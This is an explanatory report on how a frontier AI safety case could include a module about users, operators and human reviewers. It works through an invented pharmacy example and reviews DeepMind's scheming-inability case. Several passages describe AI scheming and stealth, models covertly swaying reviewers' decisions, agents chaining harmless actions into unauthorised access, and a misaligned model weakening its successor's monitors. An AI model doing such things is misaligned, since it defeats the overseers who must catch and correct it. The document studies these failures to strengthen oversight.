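# What a user and operator module of a frontier AI safety case could contain

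## Safety cases, modules and the people around a frontier model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In several industries, a company writes one before a major decision, such as opening a plant, and a reviewer probes the reasoning before the decision-makers rely on it. Since about 2024, researchers and AI companies have worked on safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Most of that work concerns what the model can do and whether it would try to do harm. A user and operator module, which is a proposal rather than an established practice, would cover the people who use the model, the companies that build products on it and the staff who check its work.

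Safety cases entered British nuclear regulation in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators moved from checking compliance with rules to setting goals, which companies had to argue they met. Offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, the railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham accident, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The method has critics. The review of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise, and there is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most practitioners think they work.

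*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The writer starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe and has to persuade the reader otherwise. The argument must also be about an outcome. "We tested the model with the best available methods" describes a process, so a reader can accept it without learning whether the system is safe.

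### A claim, its evidence and its defeaters

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a frontier model to draft replies to customers' questions about their medicines, and a pharmacist reads each draft before it goes out. The example and its numbers are invented.

The chain's claim is that no more than 1 in 100,000 replies gives a customer dangerous advice. The evidence is from two experiments. In a test on several thousand questions, the model wrote a dangerous draft for about 1 in 1,000. In a trial with seeded faults (bad drafts planted in the pharmacists' work), the pharmacists caught 99 out of 100. The argument is that a dangerous reply reaches a customer only if the model writes it and the pharmacist misses it, so the rate is 1/1,000 multiplied by 1/100, or 1/100,000.

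A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of this argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sets out a common way to classify defeaters by what they target. A rebutting defeater targets the claim. For example, the chain's complaints log shows three dangerous replies among the last 50,000, six times the limit. An undermining defeater targets the evidence. Here, the testers took their questions from a textbook that the model had probably seen in training, so its score overstates its ability. An undercutting defeater targets the step from evidence to claim. The pharmacists in the trial knew they were being tested, and they had no queue at the counter. The planted errors may also have been crude, such as a dose ten times too high, while the model's own errors are plausible enough for a tired reader to miss. The conclusion could then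 be false even if both figures are accurate.

Evidence about people is especially easy to undercut because people behave differently when the setting changes. *Defeater Cards* (2026), which proposes a standard form for recording defeaters, gives a mismatch between the scope of the evidence and the scope of the claim as one example.

Under Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases, an open defeater (a doubt that nobody has settled) leaves a claim unsupported, along with every claim that rests on it, up to the top of the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this rule to frontier models. In the pharmacy, a doubt about the queue at the counter removes support for the top claim even though nobody has questioned the model's test. The chain can repeat the trial in working shops and refute the doubt, or record it as a residual risk and argue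 that the risk is tolerable. The original proposal, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), also recommends deliberately searching for defeaters, including by writing a countercase that argues the system is not safe, because people who build a case for their own system tend to interpret the evidence in its favour.

### Why large cases have modules

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated in 2024 that a full safety case for an AI system could easily run to hundreds of pages. No single team could write one, since the evidence would come from machine-learning tests, network security, user studies and records from companies the developer does not control. Engineers in other fields divide such cases into modules. Each module proves certain claims, called guarantees, and lists its assumptions. In the pharmacy, one module could guarantee that the model writes at most one dangerous draft in 1,000.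 Another could guarantee that pharmacists let through at most one dangerous draft in 100, assuming that no pharmacist reads more than, say, thirty drafts an hour.

This arrangement lets teams work without knowing what is inside each other's modules, which is the aim of *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024). Goal Structuring Notation, the most widely used way of drawing safety cases, has a symbol for this arrangement. *ACCESS* (2024) gives the simplest example, in which a contract module binds a module for component A to a module for component B. In the contract, somebody has to check that each assumption matches a guarantee elsewhere, or that another organisation has agreed to supply one.

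How to divide a safety case into modules is a matter of judgement. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) favours matching modules to the responsibilities of different parties and building the whole case from them, whereas others write one large case and then divide it. It reports, from experience rather than measurement, that this makes cases simpler and modules easier to reuse. The approach suits a frontier model well because the developer, the company that builds the product and the person who reads the output each control different things, and a claim about one of them needs evidence that the others may not have.

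Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to separate cases for separate stages of a model's life, such as a "pretraining safety case", because the stages affect one another and the value of a safety case lies in judging the whole. Their objection also applies to a module about people. How carefully a pharmacist reads depends partly on how often the drafts are wrong, so a guarantee about pharmacists holds only for a model of roughly the quality they are used to. Modules can handle this if the contract states that assumption and the chain repeats the trial when it changes the model. If nobody writes the assumption down, the modules will appear to fit together even when the guarantee no longer holds in the pharmacy.

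### Users, operators and reviewers

A user is a person who gives the model tasks or acts on its output. A father who asks a pharmacy's app whether his daughter's new cough syrup is safe with her asthma medicine is a user, and so is someone who opens a free account to get help making a poison. The module has to make claims about both kinds of user.

The pharmacy chain is the operator, an organisation that builds a product on a developer's model and sets its instructions and access. Its product team writes the standing instructions (answer questions about medicines that the chain dispenses, send questions about pregnancy to a doctor), decides who may log in, and chooses whether a pharmacist sees every draft or one in ten. Operators are easy to leave out of a frontier safety case because the developer writes it. Buhl and colleagues' definition of a frontier developer excludes companies that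 build products on frontier systems, but they count who can access the model, and how, as a key part of the setting in which a case holds. If the case depends on something an operator does, the developer must therefore secure it by contract or inspection, or else assume it.

A reviewer checks a model's output and can stop it. One example is a pharmacist with forty of the model's drafts waiting and four people at the counter. Reviewers need not work for the operator. A programmer who lets an AI agent edit his code and approves each command is both user and reviewer. Developers have reviewers too. For example, reviewers at OpenAI must pause a model's activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

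*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) bases its principle on human oversight on the fact that people cannot approve every action of an agent that takes long sequences of actions, and it divides oversight duties between developers and deployers. Under this division, developers should build the interfaces through which an agent pauses to ask for human input. Deployers, who are mostly what this report calls operators, should choose which kinds of oversight suit their setting and how often a person intervenes.

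Readers from other industries may know "operator" in a different sense. In a nuclear power station, the reactor operator is a person at the control panel. Writers on aviation safety often use the word for a pilot, although aviation regulators also call an airline an operator. Some of the literature on AI follows the control-room usage. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), an operator may monitor a system's individual outputs while a domain expert looks at borderline cases. Both would be reviewers in this report.

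### How a model can pass while the system fails

The pharmacy example shows what goes wrong when a safety case covers only the model. Suppose pharmacists in working shops with queues catch only 60 of every 100 dangerous drafts instead of 99. Their miss rate, the share of dangerous drafts they let through, is then 40 per cent. The model still writes one dangerous draft in 1,000, as its test showed, but dangerous replies now reach customers 40 times in 100,000, which is forty times the limit.

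The chain then buys a better model that halves the rate of dangerous drafts, to 1 in 2,000. The pharmacists now see a bad draft so rarely that they begin to skim, and their miss rate rises to 90 per cent. As a result, 45 in every 100,000 replies are dangerous and reach customers. More customers come to harm, even though the new model passed its test by a wider margin. The numbers are made up to show that this can happen, and are not evidence of how often it does.

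Human oversight can fail even when people are paying attention. Habli and colleagues point to workplaces where people do not feel safe to disagree with an AI system's decisions, so formal oversight has little effect. If head office ranks its pharmacists by replies per hour, a pharmacist who stops to query a draft falls in the ranking. No test of the model would reveal this. Habli and colleagues therefore place the model inside a larger argument about the whole system, including software, hardware and the people who work with it. That argument needs evidence for its risk controls, including human oversight.

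Other industries have long made a separate argument about the people who work with a system. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic management organisation, has published guidance on a "human factors case", which a project team prepares alongside the safety case for a new system to cover matters such as workload, training, staffing and the design of controllers' screens. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's plan for staff reviews of reactor designs has a separate chapter on human factors engineering. These precedents show that such an argument is practical where tasks are fixed and staff are trained and licensed, but the public users of a frontier model choose their own tasks and have no training or licence.

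### Where frontier developers stand

Research on safety cases for frontier models has so far included little about people. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative case in which anyone with a free account can reach the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a member of staff. The evidence in the sketch consists of a risk identification report, consultations with experts, capability tests, a report from outside testers who attacked the system, and a forecast of later gains in capability. None of it concerns what the member of staff does with a flag. This gap matters little in the sketch, which rests on the claim that the model is too weak to do serious harm, and which Buhl and colleagues do not present as sufficient. The gap would matter a good deal for a model that could do serious harm and depended on safeguards.

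Feakins and colleagues make a related complaint about Hilton, Buhl and colleagues' *Safety Cases*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute. As they read it, the paper implies that arguments from an organisation's culture and training matter only for weak systems. They argue instead that the more capable and opaque a model is, the more its safety depends on the organisation around it. Another paper from the institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues' *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, concedes that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system, and that even the wording of the top claim is an open problem.

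OpenAI has gone furthest in public during 2026. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. According to 卜's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines assign someone from another team to look for holes in the safety argument and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time.

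All these people are OpenAI's own staff. That account also includes auditors and affected third parties, but not users and operators. This fits the guidelines' scope, since OpenAI says they do not cover internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Even for the staff, a veto is a process in the sense that Buhl and colleagues warn about. A claim about outcomes would state how often the leaders stop a run they should stop, and would need evidence for the figure. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the list as a good aspiration but doubted that completing all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

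On 18 November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases", and described a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use and from there to release. Outside checks have begun too, and they also focus on the model. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose initial work it described as "complementing our safety cases" (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). One of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI's leaders later proposed that every developer should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models are about to cross a set capability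 threshold, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. For the first threshold, they would concentrate on how well the models can be monitored.

Google DeepMind has also written a safety case on whether its model can scheme, and *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges that case's reliance on human oversight. A search of research preprints and OpenAI's news pages found no developer's module about users, operators and reviewers. The search did not cover the sites of Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, so one of them may have published such a module.

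## What the module would promise and what it would assume

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Nearly all of the evidence concerns the model, but the case depends on a claim about people. Writing out that claim shows what a user and operator module would have to contain.

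*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets out the argument that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness. A model with basic situational awareness knows facts about its own deployment and can use them. Google DeepMind ran five evaluations of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that the model lacked what it would need to cause severe harm.

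The pass mark for the stealth tests depends on the premise that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm." If ordinary supervision at a company stops all but the most skilled saboteurs, a model under comparable supervision would have to match their stealth to cause severe harm. If ordinary supervision is weaker, a model could score below the best humans on every stealth test and still be stealthy enough to do so.

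Google applied the same reasoning to its next model. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that the model solved three of eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Google added that it did not tie these tests to explicit criteria for accepting risk because the research behind them was at an early stage.

### The external review of April 2026

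Six people reviewed the case, each working about one day a week for three months. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI, and included Robin Bloomfield, one of the two people who devised Assurance 2.0, the method they used. Each member first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid groupthink. The team then modelled the system, traced routes to severe harm, weighed the evidence and wrote three countercases. One of these attacks the reliance on human oversight, on five grounds:

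- Google DeepMind did not specify the oversight. It left undefined who reviews the model's work, who can approve an action, how quickly someone can intervene, how a concern reaches senior staff and who can shut the model down.
- It asserted that ordinary oversight of humans prevents severe harm, without demonstrating it. The diagram of the argument cites "threat modelling and examples", but the team found only a short paragraph of analogy.
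- AI systems differ from employees. They work faster, produce more than people can read, and may have narrow skills that a human checker cannot follow. Many copies of one model can also make the same mistake at once.
- Oversight in practice is likely to be weaker than the case assumes, because companies save money by reducing it and people check less as their trust in a system grows.
- Human checkers fail in predictable ways, through tiredness, time pressure, excessive trust in automation and manipulation by the model. In Google DeepMind's own decision sabotage test, models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection.

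The team cited two accidents as evidence that ordinary oversight can fail. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes, costing the firm more than $460 million. In each case, one bad change passed through ordinary controls and reached a powerful system without anyone needing to hide anything.

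These examples refute the premise as Google DeepMind worded it, but some are stronger than others. Google DeepMind had left severe harm undefined, so the team set a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss falls below that threshold. CrowdStrike's exceeds it but was accidental, whereas Google DeepMind's argument concerns sabotage. The team also cites Société Générale, the French bank that lost billions of euros in 2008 because of a trader's concealed positions. That case is closer to what Google DeepMind had in mind, since the trader deliberately evaded his employer's controls. None of the three shows how often ordinary oversight fails, which is the figure a module would need.

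Google DeepMind clarified its top claim for the team before the review and could comment on a draft. Two searches found no published reply. The company's paper had listed several of the same doubts, including that firms might oversee AI less closely to save money, but the team found no estimate of these risks and no reason for accepting them. The team judged the case by the standard of a deployment decision, though it could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had meant it as research. Several of the gaps are forgivable in a research paper, and the team attributes them to the state of the field.

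### A top claim that names its people

The team's remedy for one of these doubts is to limit the claim to a specific environment with specific oversight, and to treat the safety case as inapplicable wherever that oversight is missing. A user and operator module could take this as its starting point. For the invented pharmacy chain, its top claim might read:

*Between 1 March and 31 August, customers with verified accounts ask about medicines the chain dispenses. Version 4.2 of the model drafts replies and can read the medicines database but cannot send anything. A pharmacist reads every draft, at no more than thirty an hour. Under these conditions, no more than 1 reply in 100,000 gives a customer dangerous advice.*

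The table compares the parts of this draft with what the external team found in the scheming case.

| Part of the claim | Scheming inability case | Draft claim for the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| Population | "Internal deployment", which could mean Google DeepMind's staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees | Customers with verified accounts; the chain's pharmacists |
| Task | Kinds of task and degree of autonomy not given | Questions about medicines the chain dispenses |
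| Access | Tools, network access and number of running copies not given | Reads one database; cannot send replies |
| Oversight | "Default oversight" | A pharmacist reads every draft, at most thirty an hour |
| Model version | "Model X" in the diagram; tests on particular models | Version 4.2 |
| Period | The near future, including immediate successors within four months | 1 March to 31 August |
| Outcome | Severe harm, with no threshold | At most 1 dangerous reply in 100,000 |

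The claim names a version number because developers update models between major releases. According to the external review, test results for one version guarantee nothing about the next, even if the change is small, so the chain would need to fix the version in its contract with the developer or agree which changes void the claim. The claim has an end date because evidence about people goes out of date.

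The claim "A pharmacist reads every draft" still leaves out some of the people involved. The external team distinguishes between the person who sets the system's tasks, the person who examines its output and the person who can block it or take it offline. In the pharmacy, head office sets the tasks and a pharmacist examines each draft. The pharmacist can stop one bad reply, but if the assistant starts giving everyone the same wrong dose, someone has to be able to switch it off in every branch. A complete claim would include who that person is and how quickly they can act.

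### What the module takes and what it returns

The pharmacy claim depends on facts that the module's authors cannot establish by studying people. They need at least three things from the rest of the safety case:

- **Error rates.** The team that tests the model would supply the share of dangerous drafts and the kinds of error they contain. A rate alone is not enough, because pharmacists may catch some kinds and miss others.
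- **Refusal behaviour.** The team responsible for safeguards would state which requests the model refuses and how often persistent users get round the refusals. If the developer relaxes refusals so that nurses can ask about overdoses, a malicious customer may get more help too.
- **Tool permissions.** The team responsible for access controls would state what the model can do before a person sees its work. A pharmacist's review is worthless as a safeguard if the model can send the reply first.

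In return, the module would give the rest of the case three upper bounds. The first is on accepted errors, the share of wrong answers that users act on when they could reasonably have found the mistake. The second is on missed faults, using the pharmacists' miss rate. The third is on uplift, which here means the additional success that people with harmful aims have when they can use the model. No frontier developer is known to have published a module that supplies all three.

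A bound is a stronger claim than an average. Suppose the chain's finding that pharmacists caught 99 bad drafts out of 100 came from 100 seeded faults. The best estimate of the miss rate is 1 per cent, but the result is compatible with a true rate of nearly 5 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. At a miss rate of 5 per cent, five dangerous replies in every 100,000 would reach customers, five times what the chain claimed. To support a bound of 1 per cent at the same confidence, pharmacists would have to catch all of about 300 seeded faults.

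These sample sizes limit how much the module can contribute where the possible harm is catastrophic. According to the external review, systems that could cause severe harm typically need evidence of failure probabilities around one in a billion, and no known way of testing a system purely from the outside can provide it. No plausible study of human reviewers could either. A trial with 300 faults supports a hundredfold reduction in risk at best. Other safeguards would have to provide the rest, and the reductions multiply only if the safeguards fail independently. If an automated filter and a pharmacist both miss errors that look plausible, the two together are much weaker than the product of their separate failure rates suggests.

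### How a contract holds and how it breaks

A module's guarantee holds as long as its assumptions do. In the pharmacy, the team studying pharmacists guarantees a miss rate of at most 1 in 100, provided that a pharmacist reads every draft, reads no more than thirty an hour, and meets faults of the same kinds and frequency as in the trial. The top claim of 1 in 100,000 follows only if somebody else ensures that each of those conditions is met.

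This contract has a gap. The model team promises that at most 1 in 1,000 drafts is dangerous, but the trial's result also depends on dangerous drafts being common enough to keep pharmacists from skimming. The chain could close the gap by regularly planting faulty drafts among the real ones, so that pharmacists always see about as many as they did in the trial. It would also need a way to remove every planted draft that a pharmacist approves before it reaches a customer.

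Suppose that, once the contract is complete, the developer lets the model send replies to simple questions by itself, and 30 per cent of replies go out this way. The model still writes one dangerous draft in 1,000 and pharmacists still miss only one in 100 of those they read, so both teams' figures remain correct. But the condition that a pharmacist reads every draft no longer holds. Of the 100 dangerous drafts in every 100,000 replies, 30 now go straight to customers and pharmacists miss about 0.7 of the other 70, so nearly 31 dangerous replies reach customers, against a limit of one.

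Changes on the human side can also break the contract. If the chain cuts staff and each pharmacist has to read sixty drafts an hour, nobody will know whether the miss rate is still 1 per cent, and the top claim will be unsupported until the chain runs another trial. Under a general rule from contract-based engineering, which covers both cases, a new part can replace an old one without further checks if it guarantees at least as much and assumes no more.

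Developers' existing rules mostly tie repeat assessments to changes in the model. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version of a model is assessed again before external release if its abilities have materially increased and Google believes the increase could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. A staffing cut at an operator would not meet that test, so a module about people would need its own triggers, such as a change in workload, staff training, the customers admitted or the screen on which the drafts appear.

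Guarantees can also depend on each other in a circle. Suppose the developer trains the next model on pharmacists' corrections. The model's error rate then depends on how well pharmacists review, while their miss rate depends on how often the model errs. Attaching a model version to each guarantee can break the circle, so that the error rate of version 4.3 rests on the corrections to version 4.2. The external team raises a more serious form of the problem. If AI systems help write the monitors and logging tools later used to oversee AI, a misaligned model could weaken its successor's supervision. The module would have to assume that the reviewers' tools are sound, and another part of the case would have to prove it.

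Contracts also include requirements for the model that come from people. Habli and colleagues describe a system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. One danger is that it recommends a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. The clinical claim becomes a technical one, that training penalised the model for that recommendation. A pharmacist's list of the errors that are hardest to spot could also be turned into requirements for the model.

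### Whether a general-purpose model has a definable population

The pharmacy has a short list of tasks and can count its pharmacists, but a developer that sells access to a general-purpose model may have neither a short list of tasks nor a known number of users. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, explain that this is a problem because hazards lie in the environment around a system. A claim that the system is safe therefore means little unless it specifies that environment. The US aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but assesses software only as part of a particular aircraft with a particular use. Aircraft also have trained pilots. The environment of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which others build products, is typically unknown, and the model's users may include untrained members of the public who use it in ways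 nobody planned.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the companies building applications must analyse the hazards, and that the useful question is which general claims about the model would help them most. A contract can require the developer to state error rates, refusal behaviour and permissions, and each operator to specify its own population and show that it matches the people in the trials. This answers the objection for the pharmacy, but not for a chat service that anyone can join.

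For an open service, the developer could divide users into groups and give a bound for each. Suppose, again with invented figures, that pharmacists accept 5 per cent of the model's wrong answers about medicines, nurses 10 per cent and members of the public 40 per cent. If these groups make up 10, 20 and 70 per cent of the people who ask, the overall rate is 30.5 per cent. If the developer does not know the shares, the only safe bound is the worst group's rate, 40 per cent. Even that bound fails if a group outside the study, such as teenagers or people asking in an emergency, accepts a larger share of wrong answers.

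Average uplift is the wrong measure for malicious users, because one capable person with the right help could cause severe harm. The bound on uplift has to hold for the most dangerous group that can plausibly get access, and a developer is unlikely to be able to identify that group in its usage statistics.

The objection is therefore partly right. A developer can define a population by its conditions of access, such as adults with verified accounts in certain countries, but it can guarantee behaviour only for the kinds of people it has studied. For everybody else, the safety case should rely on the model's inability to do harm or on safeguards, rather than on people's caution. A developer that wants to rely on its users' judgement would have to limit access to people whose judgement it can test.

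### Whether a separate module hides interactions

Contracts answer the objection of Feakins and colleagues to dividing a safety case, but only for effects that somebody has thought to list. The pharmacy claim shows how an effect could go unlisted. Multiplying the model's rate of dangerous drafts by the pharmacists' miss rate is exact, even if models and people don't act independently, as long as the miss rate refers to the model's own dangerous drafts. The chain measured it on planted faults, which may be easier to spot. Any difference between the two miss rates reflects the interaction between model and pharmacist, and neither team will see it in its own results.

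Some interactions appear only across many steps. The external team describes an AI agent that chains together file reads, configuration changes and other actions, each harmless alone, until it has access it should not have. A reviewer who reviews commands one at a time could have a very low miss rate for single actions and still approve the whole sequence. For such an agent, the module would have to measure missed faults over complete tasks.

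Once customers find that the assistant handles simple questions well, they may also start asking harder ones, such as about a child with several conditions or a drug bought abroad. The error rate then rises, even though the model hasn't changed, because the mix of questions no longer matches the test. The model team's guarantee may then no longer hold.

The surest check would be to measure how often dangerous replies reach customers and compare that rate with the product of the two teams' figures. Supporting a limit of 1 in 100,000 this way, at 95 per cent confidence, would require experts to examine about 300,000 replies and find no dangerous ones. Testing the parts separately takes about 3,000 drafts and 300 planted faults if no failures occur. This reduction in testing is the practical case for modules, and it depends on the planted faults being as hard to spot as real ones.

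A smaller joint check can still expose a large error. The chain's figures predict an average of 0.1 dangerous replies in every 10,000 that go out. If experts examined 10,000 of these replies and found three dangerous ones, that would be strong evidence that the two modules do not fit together, although it would not show which assumption had failed.

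## Claims about operators

A developer that found three dangerous replies among 10,000 would not know from that count which assumption had failed, and many of the assumptions depend on the operator. The developer gives operators access to its model through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's, and users see only the operator's product. More than one company can also stand between the developer and the user. If the pharmacy chain bought its assistant from a software firm that had built it on a frontier model, the two companies would share the operator's role, and the developer might not know that the pharmacies were involved.

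An operator can change at least five things without touching the model.

| What changes | Example in the pharmacy | Effect on the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Head office deletes the line that sends questions about pregnancy to a doctor | The model answers questions that nobody tested |
| Tools | The assistant gains permission to send replies | Drafts can reach customers before a pharmacist reads them |
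| Audience | People without accounts can ask questions | The people in the trials no longer match the people asking |
| Logging | The chain stops storing the drafts that pharmacists reject | Nobody can tell whether the model's error rate has risen |
| Reviewers | Counter staff take over from pharmacists | The miss rate from the trial no longer applies |

### Four claims and the evidence for them

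To rule out such changes, the module would have to claim that operators deploy the model within the stated use, keep the safeguards the case depends on, staff and train their reviewers, and report incidents and changes. These claims are proposals, and no frontier developer is known to have published evidence for any of them.

For the pharmacy, the claim about stated use might be that at least 99 per cent of the questions the assistant answers concern medicines the chain dispenses. A contract that defines the use gives the developer grounds to end the chain's access, but it is weak evidence of what the chain does. Telemetry, the usage data that a product sends back automatically, is better evidence. If 300 randomly sampled conversations all fall within the stated use, the developer can support the 99 per cent figure at 95 per cent confidence. The sample still cannot show who is asking, because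 a question about a child's dose looks the same whether it comes from a parent or from a nurse using the assistant on a ward.

The developer also needs to know how many of its operators keep to their stated use. Suppose it has 2,000 operators, inspects 60 at random and finds no breach. At 95 per cent confidence, almost 5 per cent of operators, or nearly 100 companies, could still be in breach. If those companies include the largest, they could serve half of all users. To make a claim about users, the developer should choose which operators to inspect in proportion to their traffic.

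Technical enforcement is the strongest evidence that safeguards remain in place. If the developer runs a filter on its own servers, the pharmacy chain cannot switch it off. But the pharmacist's review happens in the chain's software. The developer could require a record of every approval, but the record would show only that somebody pressed a button. An operator that downloads a model and runs it on its own computers can also remove the developer's filters.

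Lapses by a few operators can greatly raise the average risk. Suppose that 4 in 100 operators drop human review each year, perhaps when they redesign the app, and that the developer takes three months on average to notice and restore it. At any moment, about 1 operator in 100 is working without review (0.04 × 0.25). Suppose also that 1 reply in 100,000 is dangerous with review, and 100 in 100,000 without it. If all operators handle the same number of replies, the average is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100, or about 2 in 100,000, which is double the rate if every operator kept review in place.

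To test the claim about reviewers, an auditor could check staff rotas, training records and the number of drafts each person approves per hour. How often trained reviewers catch errors is a separate question, but an operator can make good review impossible. Kasneci and Kasneci, in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (2026), warn that human review can become nominal when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. A rota shows that a pharmacist was on duty, but not that she had time to read the drafts or permission to hold one back. The chain can also put on extra staff for an audit if it knows the date.

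The claim about reporting is the hardest to check, because an operator that has no incidents looks the same as one that doesn't report them. Comparing the operator's reports with an independent source can help. Suppose the chain reports 20 dangerous replies in a year, and the developer's own review of a sample of traffic finds 10, of which 4 are among the chain's 20. The chain reported 40 per cent of the incidents the developer found, which suggests that its 20 reports are about 40 per cent of all incidents, for a total of around 50. This estimate assumes that the developer's review is as likely to find an incident the chain reported as one it didn't report. If both tend to find the obvious incidents, the true total is higher.

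The developer can detect an operator's changes more easily when they appear in API requests. Each request normally includes the operator's standing instructions and list of tools, so the developer can automatically compare them with the versions in the safety case. This doesn't work if the developer has agreed not to keep or inspect the operator's traffic, and it can't detect changes that don't appear in requests, such as a staffing cut.

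### Two safety cases in English health IT

England has had a version of this division since 2009. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes two standards for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the hospitals and other care organisations that deploy their products. Manufacturers and deploying organisations must each produce a clinical safety case. A manufacturer can reuse one case for every customer, but each deploying organisation has to write one for its own setting.

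Hadi Shahidipour of NHS England explains in *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (2026) that the manufacturer must give the deploying organisation its safety case report. The report lists the risks the manufacturer found, the controls it built in and any "transferred risk control measures", which the organisation has to put in place. The organisation also accounts for hazards in its own setting, such as changes to the way staff work, their training and connections to other systems. The manufacturer has to keep managing risk as customers report clinical incidents. A transferred control is an assumption in the manufacturer's case that the organisation's case has to guarantee.

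One example is the *Clinical safety case report* from Concentric, a company that makes software for recording patients' consent to treatment. The report finds every risk tolerable, but this finding relies partly on Concentric's customers. Between ten and twelve hazards, depending on the software's connections to other systems, include controls that the healthcare organisation must put in place. Concentric tags these controls in its hazard log, and a hospital can copy the tagged entries into Concentric's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*.

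Copying makes a control less likely to get lost between the two companies. The template also contains a prewritten conclusion that all hazards are acceptable or tolerable and no further mitigation is necessary. A hospital in a hurry could adopt that sentence without checking its own wards. A frontier developer that gave a template to thousands of operators would face the same problem.

NHS England already applies the arrangement to generative AI in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, updated in July 2026, which covers software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes. Under this guidance, organisations should write their own DCB0160 case and ensure that the supplier has completed DCB0129. They should also have staff approve each output before anyone acts on it, and monitor accuracy with data they collect independently of the manufacturer.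 NHS England warns that users may unintentionally use such a product beyond its intended purpose, so the claim about stated use depends on users as well as operators.

The two standards cover the maker of the health IT product and the organisation that uses it, but not the developer of an underlying model. A company that builds a scribe on another company's frontier model is therefore responsible for a component it did not train.

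Compliance has been poor. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025 (*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*). Among the tools for which organisations supplied assurance data, 17.3 per cent had both a manufacturer's safety case and a deployment safety case, and 70.1 per cent had no documented assurance. Twelve organisations held the manufacturer's case for every tool they used, but only three held their own deployment case for every tool. A missing document does not prove that a tool is unsafe, and some hospitals may have taken precautions without writing them down. But nobody monitors compliance centrally, so a manufacturer could not safely assume that the controls it had transferred to an organisation were in place.

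The same researchers later looked for the causes. According to BMJ Group's August 2026 summary of their follow-up study, NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time equivalent clinical safety officers, the clinicians responsible for this work. The earlier survey found an average of 107 digital tools in each trust, so one full-time officer would cover about 80 tools on average, with fewer than three working days a year for each. Officers usually did the job alongside other duties, and 11 organisations had made it part of a senior leader's role. The researchers also blamed poor understanding of the standards, immature governance and ineffective assurance processes.

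Health bodies must "have regard to" the 2018 versions of the standards, which remain in force. This duty is weaker than Oskrochi and colleagues' phrase "legal requirements" suggests. Parliament created a stronger duty to comply, which took effect in July 2025, and since February 2026 the government has been able to extend it to IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards. Its consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, and all its focus groups had named AI governance as a gap.

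### What the law asks of deployers

The EU AI Act also divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market. A deployer uses the system in its work. The software firm that sells an assistant to pharmacies would be a provider and the pharmacy chain a deployer, while a company that builds its own assistant could be both. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a deployer that modifies a system can become its provider and take on a provider's duties.

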